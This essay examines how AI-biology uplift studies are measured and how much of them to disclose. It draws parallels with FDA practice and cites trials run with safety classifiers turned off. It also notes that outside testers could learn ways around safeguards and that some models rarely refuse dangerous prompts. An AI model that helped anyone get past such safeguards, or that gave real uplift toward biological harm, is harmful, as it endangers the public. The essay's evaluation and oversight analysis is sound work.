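| Participant numbers | 60 people in each group | Weak | None |
| Protocol | Recruitment, time limits and marking, plus the prompts and tools supplied | Moderate, because rivals could copy the design | None for recruitment or time limits, but strong for prompts that worked |
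| Test items | The laboratory steps and questions | Moderate, because they are expensive to write | Strong if they closely match steps toward a weapon |
| Transcripts | Everything the participants asked and the model answered | Moderate, because they may reveal trade secrets or embarrassing faults | Usually the strongest |

Readers need to know how many people were in each group to judge how secure the reassuring verdict is, and an attacker learns nothing from the group size. With 60 people in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 0 to 30 points, so the model could easily be above the 20-point threshold. If each group had 600 people and the percentages were the same, the interval would run from about 10 to just under 20 points, and the verdict would be much more secure.

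Suppose the report described a failed trial of a new painkiller. The company would have little reason to hide the number of patients, but much more reason to hide the result, because investors would sell their shares and doctors would lose interest in the drug. The dispute over the FDA's rejection letters was largely about conclusions of this kind.

Drug companies also guard some details, especially their manufacturing methods. But a statistician doesn't need to know how a factory makes a tablet to check whether patients who took it felt less pain. In an AI-biology report, the most dangerous part is often one that a checker badly needs. The transcripts may be the only way to tell whether the model gave good advice that participants ignored, or refused because of a fault in the test software.

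If a regulator copied the FDA's rules exactly, an AI developer could keep a bad verdict confidential before release, and perhaps for much longer if it never released the model. Once the model had lost its commercial value, the prompts behind the verdict could become public even if they still worked on other models. A hazard-based policy would instead publish the conclusions by default and restrict the details much more tightly.

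### Has the FDA ever kept a test secret to prevent misuse?

Drug regulators review some tests whose details could help people cause harm. For example, some opioid painkillers come in abuse-deterrent forms, such as tablets that are harder to crush, snort or inject. The manufacturer tests these products by trying to defeat their protections, often with methods that go far beyond what most users would attempt. A full account of those tests would be a guide to tampering.

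*Insights and issues from FDA Advisory Committee meetings on abuse-deterrent opioids* (Miller, Dart and colleagues, 2017) describes how the FDA's outside advisers reviewed these products at seven meetings between September 2015 and April 2017. A typical agenda began with a closed session of about 90 minutes, open only to the company, the FDA and the committee's voting members. The company presented its exact methods and a set of codes. In the public session that followed, speakers used the codes in place of the names of tools, chemicals and test conditions.

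An FDA briefing document (2016) on Vantrela ER, a hydrocodone tablet made by Teva, used coded labels such as "Tool A" and "Solvent B" but gave many of the results in full. For example, after testers had worked on the tablets with one of the coded tools, the lowest-strength tablet released about 74% of its drug within an hour and the highest-strength tablet about 39%. The FDA's laboratory reviewers said that Teva's laboratory data did not establish any significant deterrence of abuse by mouth. Other FDA staff, looking at a study in recreational opioid users, concluded that the tablet did have deterrent properties by that route. The public could therefore see that the evidence was mixed without learning how to defeat the tablet.

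These documents look much like the invented AI report with its dangerous layers removed, but the stated reason for the secrecy was different. According to Miller and colleagues, the closed session dealt with trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FDA may also have wanted to keep tampering methods away from people who would use them, but there appears to be no documented case in which it withheld part of a drug application for that reason. The abuse-deterrent opioids are therefore a precedent for masking details, but not for citing hazard as the legal reason to do so.

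The reason for secrecy could matter later, even if the redactions look the same today. A later FDA briefing document (2018) lists Vantrela's application among those withdrawn by November 2018. Withdrawal of an approval normally opens a drug's safety and effectiveness data to anyone who asks. If the tampering tests count as such data, the commercial reason for hiding them may be largely gone, though the methods might still work on similar tablets from other companies. The FDA could perhaps still withhold the tests under its exception for extraordinary circumstances. A hazard-based rule would have required officials to consider those other tablets from the start.

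American law has a hazard-based secrecy rule close to drug regulation, but it applies to a different agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds vaccines and treatments for biological attacks and other emergencies. Its governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority*, originally required the health secretary to withhold specific technical data that revealed significant, little-known weaknesses in the country's medical or public health defences. In 2019 Congress broadened the requirement to include security assessments and information about the methods of certain high-containment laboratories.

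An earlier plan would have excluded the whole agency from the Freedom of Information Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *BARDA Returns With New Wrapping, New Approach to Secrecy* (2006) reported that a new version of the bill replaced this exclusion with a much narrower exemption for data revealing vulnerabilities.

The BARDA statute also has safeguards that suit a secret with no natural expiry date. At least every five years, the secretary must review whether withheld information still needs protection. Since 2019, the secretary has also had to report each year to two congressional committees on how often the government used the power and what kinds of requests it refused. The power is also temporary. Congress first granted it for seven years, then extended it several times, and a 2023 amendment moved its expiry to January 19, 2024. An AI law could copy the five-year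 review and the annual report without publishing dangerous details, though five years would be a long interval for a finding about an AI model.

### Could a published score help an attacker?

Publishing conclusions can do harm. A table that ranked 20 models by how much they help novices with dangerous biology would let a malicious person go straight to the model at the top. That person might be able to discover every fact in the table by trying the models one at a time, but the ranking would save effort, which makes it an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues cited a historical example in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme.

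The FDA has faced a milder version of this problem. In February 2018 it approved Apadaz, a painkiller whose maker had hoped to show that it deterred abuse. The tests failed to show this, and the drug's label describes the failure. The FDA explained that prescribers should know about such results when deciding how to use a product, but someone looking for a painkiller that is easy to abuse could read the same label.

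That decision seems right for Apadaz, partly because the drug requires a prescription. A doctor who reads the label can prescribe something else or watch a patient more closely. Most AI models have no equivalent of a prescriber, and a person who learns which one gives the most help can often start using it within minutes. The developer can check users or block dangerous requests, but it has much less control if it has released the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy.

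How much the score helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could already guess. The most capable general models are widely known to tend to be the best at biology, so an attacker may learn little from a high score for a famous model. A surprising result for an obscure model is more useful. So is a list of models that rarely refuse dangerous questions, because an attacker needs a model that can answer those questions and won't refuse them.

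In many of these cases, a short delay would be enough. The tester can tell the developer, wait for a fix and then publish, as SecureBio did with a weakness in an early model's refusals. The tester can also report that a model crossed a danger threshold without ranking it against its rivals. Permanent silence would do serious harm, because customers and governments would not know to take precautions and the developer would feel less pressure to improve its safeguards.

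The hardest case is a dangerous model whose weights are already public. Its developer can't recall the copies, so waiting for a fix may accomplish nothing. It could then be better to publish a vague warning instead of an exact score, and send the full result privately to governments and to the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. This is an exception to publishing conclusions, but it depends on particular facts about the model and doesn't justify hiding bad scores in general.

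### A rule for publishing each layer

The tester or developer can apply a simple test to each layer. Publish it if the chance that outsiders will find an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, is greater than the added chance of misuse multiplied by the harm from misuse. In symbols:

*e × C > m × H*

Here *e* is the chance that outsiders who receive the layer will find and correct an error that would otherwise remain, and *C* is the harm the error would cause. The added chance of misuse is *m*, and *H* is the harm if misuse occurs.

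The harm from disclosing a purely commercial secret is limited. A drug company can't lose more than its business is worth, and much of what it loses will usually go to a competitor. Patients may even benefit from a cheaper copy, although weaker protection could discourage companies from developing new drugs. The harm from a pandemic has no comparable limit. Lewis and colleagues put the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 million or more, and no one can be sure that a deliberate release would kill fewer. Even a very small added chance of misuse can therefore outweigh a large commercial benefit.

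An error in an AI-biology report can do as much harm as disclosure, so the scale of the possible harm doesn't always favour secrecy. The worst error is a false verdict of safety, because it can lead to an attack that stronger safeguards would have prevented. If secrecy and disclosure could each lead to the same pandemic, its size cancels out, and the decision depends on which makes it more likely.

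Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an uncorrected error would raise the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000.

| What to release, and to whom | Chance of finding the error | Risk removed | Risk added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant numbers, to everyone | 2% | 2 in a million | Practically none | Publish |
| Transcripts, to everyone | 5% | 5 in a million | 20 in a million | Withhold |
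| Transcripts, to ten vetted reviewers | 4% | 4 in a million | 1 in a million | Share |

The reviewers are less likely than the public as a whole to find the mistake, but they are also much less likely to misuse what they read. It can therefore be right to share a transcript with them even when publishing it would be wrong.

The rule also means that a developer that declares its model safe should usually have to reveal more than one that declares its model dangerous, as some of the experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum recommended. If a developer wrongly says that its model is dangerous, the usual harm is lost sales and a delay for people who would have benefited, which may be considerable but is limited.

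Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, offers a more practical version for biosecurity research. Teams score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and the two scores place the work in a risk group. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group. For that group, the framework recommends publishing the results without the methodology or sensitive datasets, which closely resembles open conclusions with restricted details. The teams also describe the benefits that would be lost through restriction, and their organisation's leaders make the final decision.

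Scores from 1 to 5 can hide the cases that matter most. The RAND framework warns that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of the same harm may get the same score, even though the second has 100 times the expected harm. It recommends particularly careful judgment, and perhaps a direct calculation, for very unlikely but extremely severe events. Many AI-biology findings would involve such events.

Judging layers one at a time can also miss the danger of combining them. Lewis and colleagues compared hazardous knowledge to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to publish. A task description and a list of the tools supplied may each be safe alone, but a skilled reader could combine them. Someone should therefore read the proposed public version as a whole, alongside earlier reports on the same model.

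Uncertainty about a hazard adds some weight to the case for caution, because a developer can publish a withheld layer later but can't take back a published one. Lewis and colleagues thought such uncertainty was usually a reason for care, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They added that this makes information clarifying the size of a hazard very valuable. For an AI-biology report, this supports withholding a transcript whose hazard is uncertain while publishing sample sizes, marking methods and anything else that helps readers judge the verdict.

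### When the motives are mixed

The obvious objection is that secrets seldom have a single motive. An AI developer's document can contain both a trade secret and a hazard. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers what could happen if outside testers could retrain a model and examine its safety classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The testers would learn ways around the safeguards, and an attacker could use those methods if they leaked. The developer's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public, and some forms of access could reveal details of the model's size and design to a competitor.

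A developer that calls a finding an information hazard could mean that it endangers the public or that it would hurt the company. Bostrom's typology includes an "enemy hazard", in which information makes an adversary more dangerous, and an "intellectual property hazard", in which a rival firm gains an advantage. It also includes an "embarrassment hazard", and he noted that damage to a company's reputation can cost billions of dollars. A developer could truthfully call an embarrassing test result an information hazard in Bostrom's broad sense, and leave readers to assume that it was withholding the result to protect them from terrorists.

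Biologists have faced the same suspicion. Lewis and colleagues discussed a case in which researchers withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin, and later tests by other laboratories contradicted important parts of the original findings. They quoted the microbiologist Paul Keim's warning that it is unethical to impede competing researchers "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Keim accepted that scientists should reduce the risk of misuse, but thought they also had a duty to let others work on countermeasures. The case shows that secrecy can protect a mistake as effectively when it is a sincere safety precaution as when it is selfish. It doesn't prove that the original researchers had bad motives.

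In drug regulation, secrecy meant to protect a company can also protect the public. Coding the opioid tests may have kept tampering methods from the public, even though the official reason was commercial. That benefit was somewhat accidental, since Teva could presumably have waived its confidentiality.

A regulator can deal with most of this without discovering a developer's true motive, by requiring a separate reason for each redaction and applying different rules to each reason. A commercial redaction would expire after a set period and could never cover the verdict. A hazard redaction could last longer, but someone with biological expertise and no financial stake would have to confirm that the passage was dangerous. A passage that qualified on both grounds would stay closed after the commercial protection ended only while the hazard remained.

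Readers can also check whether a developer redacts consistently. Prompts that draw out dangerous advice are no safer to publish when the model does well. If a developer prints detailed examples in reports that make its model look safe, but removes the same kind of material when the model does badly, its claim to be withholding material for safety becomes hard to believe. An agreed disclosure plan makes this easier to spot because the developer has to choose its redactions before it knows the result.

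Trade secrets are also a much weaker reason for refusing access to a vetted reviewer than for refusing to publish. Charnock and colleagues listed protections that other industries already use, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where reviewers can read documents on site. A confidentiality agreement may be enough for a commercial secret because the developer can sue over a leak. For a dangerous transcript, the developer can also screen reviewers and make them read it on site. If it still refuses to show the evidence to anyone outside the company, it should have to explain why those protections would fail.

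## How can uplift be measured when the real outcome cannot be tested?

Uplift depends on what an attacker would have managed without AI, which nobody can observe. A drug's effect is just as hypothetical. A trial can count strokes, but if a patient takes a pill and has no stroke, no doctor can watch the same patient go without the pill. Researchers get around this by assigning patients to groups at random. The groups are then alike on average, so the stroke rate among patients on a placebo estimates what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug.

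AI studies can use random assignment, as drug trials do. A stroke trial can then count the strokes in each group, but no one may give an AI model to half of a group of volunteers and count how many in each half carry out a biological attack. Testers have to measure a safer outcome and then argue that it is a good indicator of the real one.

### What the number means

Written as a formula, with P for probability, uplift is:

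*uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)*

Neither probability means much until the testers specify who is attempting the task, what counts as success, how long people have and what they may use instead of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term partly because the phrase doesn't specify the study's design or the quantity it estimates.

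Some researchers define uplift differently. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how far a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine. A model could do that by giving excellent answers that a novice can't put into practice, leaving the novice's own uplift close to zero.

Uplift can also be reported in several units. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, the rate rises by 5 percentage points and doubles, while the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by a factor of 2.1. If AI raises the rate from 40% to 80%, the rate also doubles, but it rises by 40 points and the odds grow by a factor of 6.

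### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the scorers didn't know which group a sample came from.

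The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers turned off. The group gained access to GPT-5 partway through.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

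AI may have helped people grow cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%). In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

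### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people worked only on a computer. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific fields alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each usually did one task, either with or without AI. The models were again from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

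AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of roughly 12 percentage points. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists had scored 22.2%, although they had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them.

Zhang and colleagues described the AI users as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the claim that the novices were 4.16 times more accurate.

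That review contrasts the two studies and suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, and transcripts from the laboratory trial give it some support. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong answers when asked to choose DNA fragments and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the studies also differed in their participants and in what counted as success, and answering one question correctly is much easier than finishing weeks of connected laboratory work.

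### Developers' planning trials

AI developers have mostly tested planning, by asking people to write a plan or protocol that experts grade. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of whether Claude helps people plan how to acquire a bioweapon, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it assessed.

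This was the trial whose unpublished marking scheme Ho and Berg had criticised. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and the group using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The internet group averaged 25%, so the AI groups must have averaged about 63% and 42%.

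Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had said beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

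Oddly, an earlier group using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the gap, but with ten people in each group it may also be chance.

Other exercises have no comparison group, so the organisers ask people to guess what would have happened without AI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Anthropic's account of one such exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, but asked what number would have changed the verdict.

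These guesses are weak evidence. Drug trials use placebos largely because patients are poor judges of whether a pill worked. In the laboratory trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the group that had AI became less convinced that it was helping.

Models have improved a good deal since the two studies of novices. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with o3's earlier 44%. Anthropic announced a further upgrade in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Hong and colleagues cautioned that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst frontier models could do, and they expected novices to get better at using AI too.

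### Too few successes to count

Even well-run trials of difficult tasks have a statistical problem, because so few novices succeed that the result depends on a handful of people. The following illustrative figures use a standard approximation and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Chance of detecting the difference with 76 people per group | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
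|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Under 10% | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | About 22% | About 430 |
| 5% | 15% | About 55% | About 140 |
| 20% | 40% | About 79% | About 80 |

In the second row, AI doubles a novice's chance of success, but a trial about the size of Hong and colleagues' would miss the effect nearly four times out of five. The testers would expect about four successes in the group without AI and eight in the group with it, and a gap of that size often arises by chance when AI makes no difference.

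Hong and colleagues had planned for the easier conditions in the last row of the table. Based on pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. All these estimates for the novices were too high. Using the observed success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because they tested for a difference in only one direction. Other trials have been smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a laboratory pilot with ten people and a planning exercise with 15 teams.

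A drug company studying a rare outcome can enrol thousands of patients and follow them for years. AI testers would struggle to do the same. If everyone attended every session, 153 people would spend nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. With 430 people in each group, participants would spend about 134,000 hours there, and the models would be out of date before anyone had analysed the results.

Drug regulators also have a stricter test for claims that a difference is small. In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. The company sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the whole confidence interval has to fall inside that margin, so failing to find a significant difference is not enough.

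An AI developer that claims low uplift could meet the same standard. The counts in the laboratory trial give a 95% interval of roughly minus 10 to plus 7 percentage points for the uplift on the core tasks. That would rule out an uplift of 10 points for those novices and models, but not an uplift of 5. Someone would have to decide before the trial how large an uplift is dangerous. Even 1 point could be too much if thousands of people might attempt an attack.

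### A stand-in that misled doctors

Researchers can learn more from a small trial by measuring something more common than final success. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint because it stands in for the outcome that matters. A company can test a blood pressure drug with far fewer patients if it measures blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known warning about surrogates. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The trial's researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients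 taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate, extra heartbeats, in every one of these patients, but they caused roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

The extra heartbeats did predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that reducing them with a drug would also reduce deaths. Capability tests can lead to a similar mistake, because a model that answers more questions correctly might still give a novice confident advice that ruins the experiment.

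The laboratory trial contains a mild example. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last step of assembling DNA, where the internet group did slightly better. Progress through the early steps was a poor guide to who would finish that task, although the numbers were too small to show that AI did any harm.

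### What would validate a benchmark?

Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate for strokes through many trials, in which different kinds of drug lowered blood pressure and also prevented strokes. To validate a biology benchmark in the same way, researchers would need a range of AI models with different scores and a record of how much each one had changed the success rate of real attacks. No such record exists, and researchers could not ethically create one.

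A benchmark score might predict how well a model helps someone at a computer, which might predict how well it helps in a laboratory, which might predict how well it would help with an attack. Researchers cannot test the last prediction by experiment, but they can test the first two with harmless tasks by running several models through the same benchmark and the same human trial. If the models with higher scores consistently gave people more help, researchers would have more reason to trust the benchmark.

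So far the evidence for those links is thin. By the time of the laboratory trial, a leading model could beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet access to several strong models did not clearly improve novices' completion rates. This suggests a high score is a poor guide to what beginners can do in a laboratory. One trial with nine successes can't settle the question, and this one covered only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

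Ho and Berg argued that benchmarks are more informative when models do badly. A model that fails simple questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, but passing does not show that a model would be useful. Benchmarks therefore offered more reassurance when models often did badly. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology test and passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on both of its long virology tasks.

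A laboratory trial can also mislead in either direction. Ho and Berg noted that it may overstate the danger if the substitute task is too easy or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may understate the danger because a real attacker could have more time and determination than a paid volunteer. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

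Overall uplift also depends on how the steps combine. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and AI raises each chance to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%, so a modest gain on each step more than doubles the overall chance of success. But if one of the steps has only a 1% chance of success and AI doesn't help with it, the overall chance rises from about 0.06% to 0.13%. A trial that left out that step would greatly overstate the uplift in percentage points.

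Using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones in tests is another source of error. Ackerman and colleagues pointed out that the published information about traditional weapon agents differs from that about their usual substitutes. Some laboratory details are scarcer for the weapon agents, while the history of weapons programmes is easier to find. Models learn from published text, so they could be better or worse with the real agent than with its substitute.

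### The FDA's Animal Rule

The FDA's Animal Rule, in force since 2002, is the closest thing in drug law to an uplift test. It lets the agency approve a treatment on evidence from animals if human trials of effectiveness would be unethical and studies after accidental exposure are not feasible. For example, a company cannot infect volunteers with anthrax to see whether its treatment saves them.

The rule accepts the substitute evidence only if scientists understand reasonably well how the disease or poison causes harm and how the treatment prevents it. The treatment should work in more than one species, unless a single species is an especially well-understood model for humans. The animal studies must measure something clearly related to the benefit sought in humans, usually survival. The company also needs enough data to choose a human dose, and it must still test the drug's safety in people.

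Even under these conditions, animal studies can fail to predict how well a drug works in people. In 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox after studies in which most treated monkeys and rabbits survived related viruses that killed nearly all the untreated animals. The monkeys were infected with monkeypox virus, which causes mpox in people. In a later trial of 597 people with mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the drug healed lesions no faster than a placebo. The comparison isn't exact, because most people recover from mpox without treatment and the monkeys had received a lethal dose of the virus. The trial still shows how far a result in animals can be from a result in patients, though it doesn't prove that the drug would fail against smallpox.

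The parallel with AI is limited in several ways. Researchers using the Animal Rule expose animals to the real disease or a closely related one and count the survivors, but nobody in an AI trial attempts anything close to an attack. An attacker, unlike a virus, can also study the trial and choose a different approach, looking for the easiest route and the most helpful model.

The two kinds of evidence also support opposite claims. A drug company uses animal studies to show that a drug works, while an AI developer usually wants to show that its model does not help enough to be dangerous. The developer's claim is harder to establish because a later user might be more skilled than anyone in the trial. If an outbreak occurs, the drug company can also study the drug in patients, and the rule requires such a study once it is feasible and ethical. An AI developer should not wait for someone to misuse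 its model before testing its claim.

Two parts of the Animal Rule would transfer well. A regulator could specify the conditions a substitute task must meet, such as agreement between several different tests. It could also copy the labelling requirement, under which patients must be told that a drug's approval rests on animal studies. An AI developer could likewise state next to its verdict that the evidence comes from novices doing harmless tasks, or from experts grading written plans.

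### What does "without AI" mean?

The second half of the uplift formula needs a definition too. Suppose 30% of novices complete a task with a new model, and the developer regards an uplift of 15 points as dangerous. The verdict then depends on what the comparison group may use. These figures are invented:

| Comparison group may use | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 5% | 25 points |
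| The internet without AI | 10% | 20 points |
| AI models from 2023 | 12% | 18 points |
| The best AI model anyone can download | 25% | 5 points |

A good argument supports the last row. If attackers can already download a model that gets them to 25%, blocking the new one prevents only a further 5 points. Models with public weights keep improving. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduced one with about 500 billion parameters in November.

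But this baseline moves with every release. If five developers in turn each release a model that raises novices' scores by 5 points over the previous model, novices end up 25 points better off, though no developer has crossed the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That is sensible in principle, but a new trial can't recreate 2023 conditions, because its participants may have learned from AI for years and some of the websites they visit will contain text that AI wrote.

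Internet access is hard to separate from AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the summaries that appear above search results, on the laboratory's devices and network. Four people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Measured uplift also depends on the quality of the non-AI material. Zhang and colleagues found uplift on seven of their eight sets of tasks. The exception was a set of long virology problems, where people without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that not having to find it removed much of the advantage AI would have given. An attacker might have to find the paper without help, but might well have access to a library.

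California's SB 53 sets a baseline in law. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes any risk from a model's answer if the public could find the information "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, which is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model would give the same one. This prevents the moving baseline in the table's last row.

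The exclusion is still hard to apply, because it concerns information, while uplift concerns what people can do. Suppose a model combines facts from 40 public papers into one clear set of instructions. Every fact is public, but the instructions may not exist anywhere in a "substantially similar form". Expert testers of Mythos Preview said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session, which is this kind of help. Advice about why one person's experiment failed is even less likely to have a public equivalent. A developer could read the exclusion narrowly and count both kinds of help as risks, or broadly and count neither. The statute doesn't require a trial to test whether people would have managed with the public sources.

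### Errors a reader can't find

The uplift formula has two parts, and a hidden mistake in either can reverse the conclusion. With Claude Opus 4, the average score in a planning trial apparently rose from 25 to 63 out of 100. Suppose the marking scheme gave 60 points for background knowledge and 40 for solving the hardest problem. The AI group might have earned all 60 background points and only 3 of the others, which would be a fairly harmless improvement, or it might have earned 23 background points and all 40 for the hardest problem. The published average would be the same in both cases, but someone who could see the marking scheme and the plans would know which had happened.

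Developers do find such faults themselves. In its April 2026 card, Anthropic dropped a set of short computational biology tasks because of new concerns about how it had specified and scored them. It said the test had played only a very limited role in earlier decisions. In September it reported growing doubts about SecureBio's test of evading DNA-synthesis screening. The automatic scoring could reject some valid designs and pass others that would not work biologically, so Anthropic planned to retire the test. Publishing these doubts was useful, but outsiders had already seen scores from both tests. Without the test items and scoring code, they had little chance of finding the problems before Anthropic disclosed them.

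Errors in the baseline are just as easy to hide. Zhang and colleagues disclosed that everyone given their long virology problems had received the key paper, so readers can see that the scores may reflect the comparison group more than the models. If the team had published only the scores, readers might have concluded that AI gives novices no help with advanced virology.

Testers can avoid some of this secrecy by choosing tasks that are safe to describe. Hong and colleagues published their success criteria, statistical plan and analysis code after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks and approved publication. Readers can therefore see that the team lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. The team explained that they had given participants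 too little material to reach the original mark.

Planning trials about real weapons test something closer to the actual danger, but their tasks and transcripts are much harder to publish. Ackerman and colleagues referred to real dangerous bacteria in some of their test prompts for realism, and had 15 experts rate the answers. They withheld the name of the model they tested because it refused so few of the prompts that publicising its performance could be an information hazard. Outsiders can read how the test worked, but they can't repeat it on the same model to check the result.

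## What would expose a wrong verdict after release?

Outsiders who can't repeat a test may still learn from what happens after release. Drug regulators rely heavily on this, since patients' illnesses can reveal what a confidential review missed.

Post-market surveillance is the collection of harm reports and health records after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell noted that the FDA can respond by changing the drug's label or taking it off the market. An approval based on confidential evidence is therefore always somewhat provisional.

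### What a million patients can show

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none has liver failure. If the true risk per patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. When none of *n* patients has the harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/*n*.

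If the true risk of liver failure were 1 in 10,000, the trials would have about a 74% chance of containing no cases. But if a million people then took the drug, it would cause about 100 cases.

Some of those cases would reach the FDA as adverse event reports. Doctors and patients can report any illness they suspect a drug caused, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. A single report proves little because the patient might have fallen ill anyway, so FDA staff look for illnesses reported unusually often with a particular drug. In 2001 Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin after reports linked it to 31 American deaths from severe muscle breakdown, a condition rare enough for a cluster of cases to stand out.

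Doctors don't report every case, often because they never suspect the drug. If they reported one in ten, the 100 cases of liver failure would produce only ten reports. That might still be enough if liver failure were otherwise very rare among these patients.

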